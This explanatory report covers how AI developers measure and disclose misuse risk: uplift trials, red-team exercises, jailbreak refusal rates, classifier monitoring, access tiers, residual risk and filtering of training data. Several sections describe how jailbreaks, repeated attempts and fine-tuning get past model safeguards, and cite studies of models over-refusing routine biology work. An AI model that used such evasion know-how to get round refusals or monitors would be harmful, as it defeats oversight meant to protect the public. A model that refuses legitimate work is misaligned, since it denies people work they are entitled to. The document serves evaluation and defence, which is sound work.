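The trial was too small to settle the question. If the true uplift were exactly 15 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 150 people in each group. With 200 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points, and the company would have to report a significant uplift. A developer that wanted reassuring results could get them fairly reliably by running small trials.

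To rule out serious uplift, the developer must set in advance the smallest uplift it considers serious, as with benchmarks, and the whole interval must fall below that threshold. In one of their sample texts, McCaslin and colleagues use a novice uplift of at least 30 points as one of several warning signs. The invented trial can't rule out an uplift that large.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating such results. Here, the statement would be roughly that among 40 novices attempting this task over two days, access to the model changed the success rate by an estimated 15 points (95% interval −14 to +44) compared with the internet alone, and that any claim about other people, tasks or models needs more evidence. This is much harder to misread than "no significant uplift".

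The same guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That suits scientists who worry about announcing effects that aren't real. In misuse testing, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely if readers treat "not significant" as "safe". The guidelines' other advice, to report the effect size with its interval, matters more here.

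### A laboratory trial and a computer trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks using non-pathogenic materials to attempt tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It was the largest trial of its kind when it came out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which came out the same month, reported on 57 novices who worked on biology problems at a computer.

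| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of computer-based problems |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems |
| Assignment | Random: 77 with models, 76 without | Random for 47 people; the other 10 alternated between conditions |
| Models | All leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Several models from the same three companies, among others |
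| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |

Only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the three core tasks, four with models and five without. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

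Other measures favoured the group with models. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. In an analysis devised afterwards that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these novices and models, a modest uplift therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

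One of the five tasks, growing cells, shows how much the way dropouts are counted can matter. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. A company could publish only the comparison that suited it. Hong and colleagues published both, and had specified in advance that the main analysis would include all participants.

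Their paper is a good model for developers in other ways too. They registered the trial beforehand, kept graders unaware of who had used a model, published their analysis code and disclosed that they had relaxed some success criteria during or after the trial. However, the methods section mentions hourly pay and a completion bonus but doesn't give the amounts or make clear whether the bonus depended on success. Participants could switch between models and gained access to GPT-5 on day 28, so the result can't be attributed to any one model. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the separate tasks into one project.

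The computer trial seems to point the other way. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that number is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones), not the share of answers that are right. The share rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without noting that it is an odds ratio. The uplift was still clearly large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

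Only ten people worked on six of the eight problem sets, taking turns with and without models. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from different people. The main text doesn't report how many people dropped out or which safeguards each model had. On one of the other two sets, participants without models did slightly better, 58.2% to 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. They also disclose that they accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of that task.

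The review suggests, based on the two trials, that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work. That is plausible, because a participant can answer a written question by copying what the model wrote, but in a laboratory they still have to carry it out. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. But the trials also differed in their safeguards, tasks and measures of success, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure the difference between digital and physical work. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that paper exercises are a good proxy for real threats.

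### The trials that developers run themselves

Developers' own trials have usually been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies. It lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants that found "no evidence of uplift" and reported no statistical method. It also gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 2.53 could describe a rise from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 76%.

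A small trial can still be useful if the researchers are frank about its limits. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people using only the internet. Its summary acknowledges that the study was too small to produce statistically significant results, but presents directly observing how people work with a model as valuable in itself.

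Larger trials rarely fit a release schedule. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. This would work only if companies can tighten safeguards after a release, so it wouldn't help with a model that people have already downloaded. Model reports would then often cite trials of older models, and readers would need to know how much the new model had improved since.

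### Documenting a red-team exercise

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends red-team exercises mainly for testing whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. Developers also use them to explore what a model can do. The exercises usually have no control group, so if the team succeeds, readers can't tell how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the team.

Suppose a company writes, "Outside experts red-teamed the model for cyberattacks and did not identify serious concerns." A reader learns almost nothing from this. The institute's list of records to keep for each exercise covers the risk it addresses, the goal, the team's composition and expertise, its resources, access and time, how far it succeeded, and its own view of the result. With those details, the company might have written:

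"Ten professional security testers, none of them our employees, each had 40 hours and ordinary paid access to the model. They tried to reach the patient records in a replica of a hospital's computer network. None succeeded, but three thought that another week would have been enough."

The reader can now compare the testers with the criminal gang in the company's threat profile. The testers may be more skilled than the gang, but the gang could spend months on the attack. The comment about another week suggests that the time limit, rather than the model's weakness, stopped the testers.

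Ten failures also don't show that the success rate is low. If each tester had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if the testers are typical of the attackers the company is worried about, the exercise rules out only success rates above roughly 26%, and only for people who stop after 40 hours.

A report should explain the testers' goal as fully as it describes the team. Testers can't attack a working hospital, so they attempt a substitute, such as breaking into a replica of a hospital network. The institute recommends choosing a substitute that is at least as easy as the real attack, counting any difficulty that safeguards add. Failure then suggests that the real attack would fail too. If the replica were harder to break into than most hospitals, the testers' failure would show very little.

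The red team's access to the model can also decide the outcome. The institute advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a restricted programming interface to the weights, and to find the lowest level at which the team can reach its goal. Testers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could find out. They should also have no incentive to fail, which is a reason to report who employs them and whether they earn more for succeeding.

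*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that a red team's findings depend on the people involved and the resources they receive, which makes the choice of attacker to imitate especially important. Using many teams and a control group can reduce this dependence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a randomised trial with 527 red teams in three groups. Experts graded the work blind, and uplift was below the study's threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological threats.

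### How test participants differ from attackers

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon or rob a real company. They also can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which features of an attacker matter and find law-abiding people who share them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that choosing participants for convenience can make the results misleading. A company's own employees may be better with technology than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know much more about weapons.

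Some features of a test make success easier than it would be in real life, and others make it harder. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers, and they didn't have to hide their work. But they could work only during four-hour sessions, were not allowed to study at home, and couldn't e-mail anyone for advice. After four hours of training in how to use language models, 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

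Attackers can also keep trying after a test has ended. They may combine several models, copy a published method, or use software that outsiders take months to build around a new model. The institute suggests compensating for these gaps in red-team exercises by giving the team extra access or splitting a hard task into parts. A developer that does this should report it, because otherwise readers will assume that an ordinary user could repeat a success achieved under these easier conditions.

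Developers can't compensate for every difference between a trial and real-world conditions, so a trial could overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects. METR treats the direction of this error as an open question for trials in biology. A report can at least list the main differences and state whether each one probably raises or lowers the result.

The largest gap may be that both 2026 trials studied novices, so they provide little evidence about a team of trained scientists trying to design something new. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. A report that cites a novice trial should therefore name the threat profiles the trial did not test.

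## Describing safeguards and the risk that remains

Benchmarks, trials and red-team exercises measure how much a model could help an attacker, but safeguards also affect how much help the attacker gets from the released product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across the many ways people use general-purpose AI.

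*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research non-profit GovAI, covers five current practices. Filtering the training data, which is part of data provenance, and further training after the initial training both act on the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply to the service that people use. Evaluation before release helps developers design the other safeguards and decide on what terms to release the model.

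For each safeguard, a reader needs to know which harms it covers, which distribution channels it runs on, what evidence there is that it works, how it has failed, and how it hinders legitimate users. A sentence like "We have robust protections against biological misuse" includes none of this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers establish evidence that a safeguard is effective before they rely on it, and the same rule is sensible for deciding what to put in the report.

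### Refusal training and other post-training methods

Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of data. The best-known kind used against misuse is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The institute also lists "unlearning", which is meant to remove harmful knowledge, and training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove later.

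These methods change the weights, so their effects carry over to every copy of the model, including downloaded ones. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Customers can sometimes retrain a model through a company's programming interface too, and the institute warns that this can make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. A report should therefore state through which channels users can alter the model, and whether the developer retested its refusals after such changes.

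Developers usually cite refusal rates as evidence that their safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model report on GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may reflect a large improvement, but it also depends on where the prompts came from. If testers collect attacks that worked on an old model, the old model will do badly on them.

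OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes this warning about a similar fixed set of prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. AI attackers had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

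OpenAI also ran a harder test in which attackers could read the model's answers and adjust their approach. With a budget of 20 attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This test is closer to how a persistent criminal would behave than a single refusal rate is. OpenAI ran both tests without its production filters and stated this clearly, so readers know that the results describe only one layer of protection.

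The institute wrote in 2025 that models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply if someone reframed the request or added text to it. A report can give the general type of failure, how often it occurred, how serious the resulting help was and whether the developer has fixed it, without printing a prompt that works. Severity is currently hard to compare across companies, but OpenAI is working with other firms on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

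A single refusal rate may not describe every user. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from them. A report on such a model should give separate refusal rates for ordinary and higher-risk accounts.

Refusals keep legitimate users from getting work done. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software around it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals. Still, a biologist choosing between a product that refuses 7% of ordinary work and one that refuses 74% would want the model report to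 include those rates.

### Ten thousand false alarms for 9.5 detections

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that gets past the model's refusals. A classifier, usually smaller and cheaper to run than the model, scores requests or answers for signs of misuse. The company can then block the answer, send the case to a human reviewer or restrict the account. Some classifiers run before the user sees the answer and some only afterwards. A report should make clear when each one runs, because detecting misuse afterwards can't prevent the user from reading that answer.

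Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,050 flagged requests is harmful.

The company could truthfully advertise "95% detection" or "99.9% of legitimate requests unaffected", but a reader couldn't work out from either figure what the reviewers' daily work is like or how much misuse gets through. That takes all four numbers, as changing one while holding the others fixed shows.

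| Change to the example | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 50% detection | 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 million requests in total | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |

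The effect of the false alarms depends on what the company does with them. If it blocks every flagged request, it blocks 10,000 legitimate requests each day, probably mostly from virologists and security testers, whose work looks most like misuse. If employees instead spend five minutes reviewing each alert, the company needs just over 100 full-time reviewers to find nine or ten real cases.

The institute suggests a cheaper arrangement in which automated methods scan everything and people check what is flagged. A company might put a second, slower classifier between the scan and the reviewers. If that classifier keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers see about 100 false alarms and 8.6 real cases a day, which two people could handle. But detection for the whole process falls from 95% to 85.5%, so a company that published only the first classifier's figure would overstate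 its protection.

The 10 harmful requests are the hardest of the four numbers to establish, because a company can count only the misuse it finds. It could have experts read a random sample, but if one request in a million is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain none about nine times in ten. The 95% is also uncertain because it comes from test prompts, and people who know about the classifier may word their requests differently. A report should explain how the company arrived at both figures.

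The number of people sending the requests also matters. If one person sends all ten, the company will almost certainly catch that person at least once and can close the account. If ten people send one request each, one request gets through every other day on average.

Overall detection also depends on which distribution channels run the classifier. Suppose it runs on the company's own app and programming interface, which carry 6 million of the 10 million requests, while a cloud provider handles the rest without it. If the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests on the company's channels, and harmful requests are spread evenly, overall detection is 57%. It will be lower once attackers learn which channel has no classifier. The institute wants developers to ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and to keep a summary of the mechanisms on each one. Developers can't monitor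 the use of downloaded weights on someone's own computer.

Published measurements suggest that products can differ widely in how often they answer hazardous prompts and refuse safe ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 biology prompts and separately scores how many hazardous prompts each model refuses and how many benign or borderline ones it answers. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the others. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. Either company could have made its product look excellent by publishing only its higher score.

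Better protection doesn't always require more false alarms. A week later, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the benign and borderline prompts and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes the change to the filters around the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already cut the biology blocks on another model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% that August to reduce false positives. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

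Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and could stop legitimate work that didn't appear to involve cybersecurity. The warning was candid, but OpenAI didn't say how often this would happen, so a hospital's security team couldn't tell whether to expect one interruption a month or ten a day.

### Who gets which version

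Some developers release one model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI first limited advanced cybersecurity work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

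Under such arrangements, a test result applies only to the configuration tested. For example, OpenAI labelled its results on one exploit-writing test as showing what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, not in its default configuration.

A useful description of access control would look something like this invented one:

"Vetted researchers can use the model without the biology filter, but only through our own programming interface. We have approved 1,400 people at 210 institutions after checking their identity, employer and purpose. We log their requests and review a random 2% each month. We have closed six accounts, two of them because someone had stolen the login details. Applicants wait nine days on average, and we can't yet vet people in most countries."

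Disclosing the two stolen logins, a known failure, is more informative than calling the vetting "rigorous". The waiting time delays legitimate users, and the country exclusions shut some of them out. The six closures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a low number could result from careful vetting or poor detection. Readers would learn more from a test in which people applied for access with false credentials.

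GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's own restrictions. It also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration. This seems right, because the general public and a vetted virologist may effectively be using different products with similar names.

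Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who has access to them. The institute suggests that developers first offer a model through an API to learn about its effects, because they have very few ways to reverse a public download. If a developer did this, its report on the downloadable model should state what it learned.

### What testing before release can change

Evaluation helps stop attackers only through the changes a developer makes in response. A report should therefore connect evaluation findings to the decisions that followed.

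SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains a good example. SecureBio got access to several configurations of OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. One had no biological safeguards, one had the model's own refusals but no biological classifiers, and others had full production safeguards. One benchmark tested whether the model would help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The production configurations refused every request. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% under the same conditions.

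The classifiers had masked weak refusals in the underlying model. SecureBio considered this important because attackers might get past the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Testing only the finished product, with its classifiers on, would have found 100% refusals both before and after the update.

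The second result is somewhat weaker evidence than the first, since OpenAI knew by then what kind of request had exposed the problem. A new set of requests would have better tested whether the fix worked beyond that benchmark. But the episode shows that a report can usefully record the configuration, the finding, the change and the retest result.

GovAI finds that current evaluations of this kind focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover all the other safeguards, which include access controls and monitoring after release. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Companies choose their own prompts and scoring rules, so one firm's 91.5% and another's 95% may not be comparable.

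### Gray Swan's comparison of models

Outside testers can make such comparisons by attacking many companies' models in the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by an AI security company, does this for chemical and biological misuse. Its metric is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and lower is better. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations that seek help with weapons. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on each of the two benchmarks by early December 2026. The most recent results were:

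| Model | Date of report | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini's safeguards against biological misuse broke about twice as often as Astra's. The relative gap narrows with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 44% chance of breaking Astra's safeguards at least once and a 72% chance of breaking Gemini's. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account long before the twentieth, so these figures are only illustrative.

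An attack's success also depends on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect new attacks, and in the one held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of those people managed to break a model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates average over all participants, so they probably understate what the most skilled could do.

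Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, so outsiders can't check how realistic the attacks are or how useful a "break" would be to someone building a weapon. The tracker's front page gives the percentages without the number of items or a margin of error. If each score came from 1,000 attempts, the margin would be about one percentage point, so the difference between 2.9% and 3.3% could easily be chance, but the difference between 2.9% and 6.2% probably wouldn't be.

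The two benchmarks measure only how well safeguards hold. A model that refused every question about chemistry would score close to zero, and a weak model whose safeguards often failed might be able to give little dangerous help. Readers need a capability score and a measure of over-refusal to interpret these figures. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but it has worked with developers, including OpenAI, which ran some of Astra's robustness tests with it.

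### From safeguards to a release decision

Residual risk is the misuse risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. To estimate it, a developer has to combine what the model could contribute to a particular threat with how often the safeguards would prevent that contribution.

Take the gang that locks up hospitals' computers for ransom. It could expect 0.15 successful attacks without a model, and 3 with one that had no safeguards. Suppose safeguards stop four such gangs in five from getting any help, so that those gangs fall back on their old methods, while the fifth gets everything it wants. The expected number of successful attacks per gang is then

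0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 3 = 0.72.

The developer could truthfully write that its safeguards remove 80% of the added risk, but a reader might not realize that the risk is still almost five times what it was without the model.

If the company had decided in advance to accept no more than one expected attack per gang, the estimate of 0.72 would leave a safety margin of 0.28. The institute recommends such a margin as a buffer for what developers can't foresee, such as attackers finding new ways to use a model or get round its safeguards. It advises a larger margin when the harm is more severe or less certain.

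Whether 0.28 is enough depends on the evidence for the 80%. The total reaches one if the safeguards stop 70% of gangs. If the 80% came from a red-team exercise in which the safeguards stopped eight teams out of ten, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. That interval includes values well below 70%, so the exercise can't support the release decision. The company could run more tests, add safeguards, release the model to fewer people, or delay the release, all of which the institute mentions.

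The all-or-nothing assumption in this example is crude, because safeguards often just make misuse slower and more expensive. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that accounts for this. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift. A safety case is an explicit argument that risk is low enough, with evidence for each step, so readers can dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

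Estimating the combined effect of several safeguards is difficult even with good data on each. If refusals fail against 8% of attacks, a classifier misses 5%, and the failures are independent, only 0.4% of attacks get past both. But wording that gets past the refusals may also get past the classifier, and if every attack the classifier misses also gets past the refusals, the figure is 5%. A developer who multiplies the two rates without testing the safeguards together could therefore understate the risk twelvefold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests, taking into account how controls work together and how secure the surrounding infrastructure is.

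Developers more often base their arguments on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. This avoids estimates that nobody can make with confidence. It also makes the framework's wording very important, as in the dispute over which safeguards OpenAI's rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The argument about biology in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI treated the model as High but not Critical, and concluded that the safeguards for High should stay in place.

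To decide on High, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skills, on the theory that practical know-how is one of the main obstacles for novices. Astra was above the threshold on three of them, including the first and third in this table:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
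| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

On the tacit knowledge test, whether Astra exceeds the threshold of 48 correct answers out of 60 depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra scores 38 if refusals count as wrong and 54 if they count as correct. It was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. If it had done equally well on those it refused, it would have scored about 52, so OpenAI's conclusion that the model exceeds the threshold seems sound. Counting all refusals as correct provides a margin of safety, as does treating the model as High now, when laboratory trials might later show that this was too cautious.

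The case that Astra has not reached Critical is weaker. It relies on four newer or retained tests, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In each, the model has to predict something, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. OpenAI names creative ideation as another important obstacle to reaching Critical, but none of the four tests measures it. Because such scores are lower bounds on the model's ability, a score just under a threshold should reassure readers much less than one far below it.

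Once a model is assigned a level, that level determines its safeguards. This rule is clear, but it treats a model that barely passes the threshold the same as one that far exceeds it. Astra's virology score was nearly twice the threshold, and a score of 32% would have counted the same way. GovAI recommends that developers specify how safeguards should strengthen as uplift increases within a level. Readers could then check whether safeguards had kept up with the change in abilities from, say, GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

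The jailbreak tests in the system card are relevant evidence about the safeguards because they include biological prompts. But they measure the model's refusals without the production classifiers, so they can't show how often an attacker would get past the whole system. To assess an argument about residual risk, a reader would want that success rate for each configuration and the threat profiles it applies to.

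OpenAI stated its release decision more directly for cybersecurity, where Astra did reach Critical. It wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its framework. Reaching Critical also affected the schedule, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. But "sufficiently" is OpenAI's own judgement, and the announcement gave no figure for acceptable risk that an outsider could check it against.

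## Reporting where training data came from and how it was filtered

Refusal training, classifiers and access controls restrict what people can get out of a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A developer can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some kinds of data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities. For example, a model trained on many virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology.

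Refusal training and filtering fail in different ways. If someone retrains a model to stop refusing, the knowledge from its training data is still there. If filtering removed the relevant papers from that data, the person has to find them first. But every filter misses some documents, and filtering has no effect on a paper that a user pastes into the conversation. Without refusal training, the model will probably help with that paper, whereas a model trained to refuse may decline to discuss it.

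### A provenance record, step by step

Data provenance covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected, filtered and altered it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's recommendation on training data doesn't describe what an adequate record looks like.

Suppose a developer trains a model partly on an archive of biology preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. A useful record would cover six things:

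1. The source. The developer names the archive and explains how it got the papers. A label like "scientific text" would fit an archive of astronomy papers equally well.
2. The collection date. The archive grows every week, so the date determines which papers the model could have read.
3. The selection rule. The developer may have used every paper, only the most cited ones, or several copies of the best ones to raise the model's science scores.
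4. The filter. The developer states what it meant to remove, how it did so, how much it removed and how well the filter worked.
5. Later additions. Developers often finish training on a smaller set of high-quality or specialised data. A filter on the first batch does nothing about papers that arrive in the second.
6. Synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model generated. A model that never saw a virology paper can still learn its contents from the answers of a model that did.

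AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed training data summaries published under EU law and found that most developers mention using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version. Outsiders therefore can't look up which pages a model might have been trained on.

The fourth step is easier for some harms than for others. The institute's examples of what to filter out include biological sequence data and known images of child sexual abuse. Developers can check images against a list of known files, but there is no comparable list for hazardous biology. Someone has to decide which papers are too dangerous, and readers need to know what definition they used.

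### The 100 hazardous documents that remain

Suppose the developer has 1 million documents, of which 2,000 are hazardous. Its filter removes 10,000 documents, including 1,900 of the hazardous ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed:

1,900 / 2,000 = 95%.

Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were hazardous:

1,900 / 10,000 = 19%.

The model then trains on 990,000 documents, 100 of them hazardous, and the developer has lost 8,100 harmless ones.

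The developer could truthfully describe that loss as less than 1% of its harmless data, but a filter for hazardous biology mostly removes biology. If the collection had 20,000 harmless biology documents and all the losses came from those, the filter removed about 40% of them.

Whether 100 hazardous documents are too many depends on what they contain. They might mention a dangerous technique only in passing, or one of them might be a review article covering most of what was in the other 1,900. Unusual vocabulary or another language can also make a document harder for a filter to catch, so the misses aren't random. Recall doesn't measure how much hazardous information the finished model can provide, so the developer has to test that too.

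The figure of 2,000 is also an estimate, because the developer can't identify every hazardous document. Random samples are of limited help here, as they are with rare misuse requests. If experts read a random 10,000 of the documents that the filter let through and found nothing hazardous, they could rule out only that it had missed more than about 300 hazardous documents in total. A report that gives a recall of 95% should therefore explain how the developer measured it.

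A stricter filter might remove 40,000 documents, including 1,990 of the hazardous ones. Recall would rise to 99.5%, but precision would fall to 5%, because the other 38,010 documents removed would be harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this kind of trade-off inevitable for filters and tests a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters, which the developer can delete after training. In an experiment with Wikipedia articles, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

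### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

The most detailed public test of filtering against misuse comes from EleutherAI, a research non-profit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming for models that knew ordinary biology but little about subjects related to biological weapons. They tested for weapons-related knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose content is fairly harmless in itself.

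Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, a program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so the researchers kept them. Under the stricter of two filters, they discarded all the others, or 8.42% of the total, which is more than eight times the share removed in the invented example.

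The looser filter differed only in the final training phase, which used a smaller set of more specialised text. A small classifier checked the documents that the blocklist had flagged and readmitted those it classified as harmless. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the test that didn't show the answer options side by side. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge or common sense. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards.

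Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those post-training safeguards, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A company that customises a downloaded model for a harmless purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident, and filtering the training data seems to reduce that danger.

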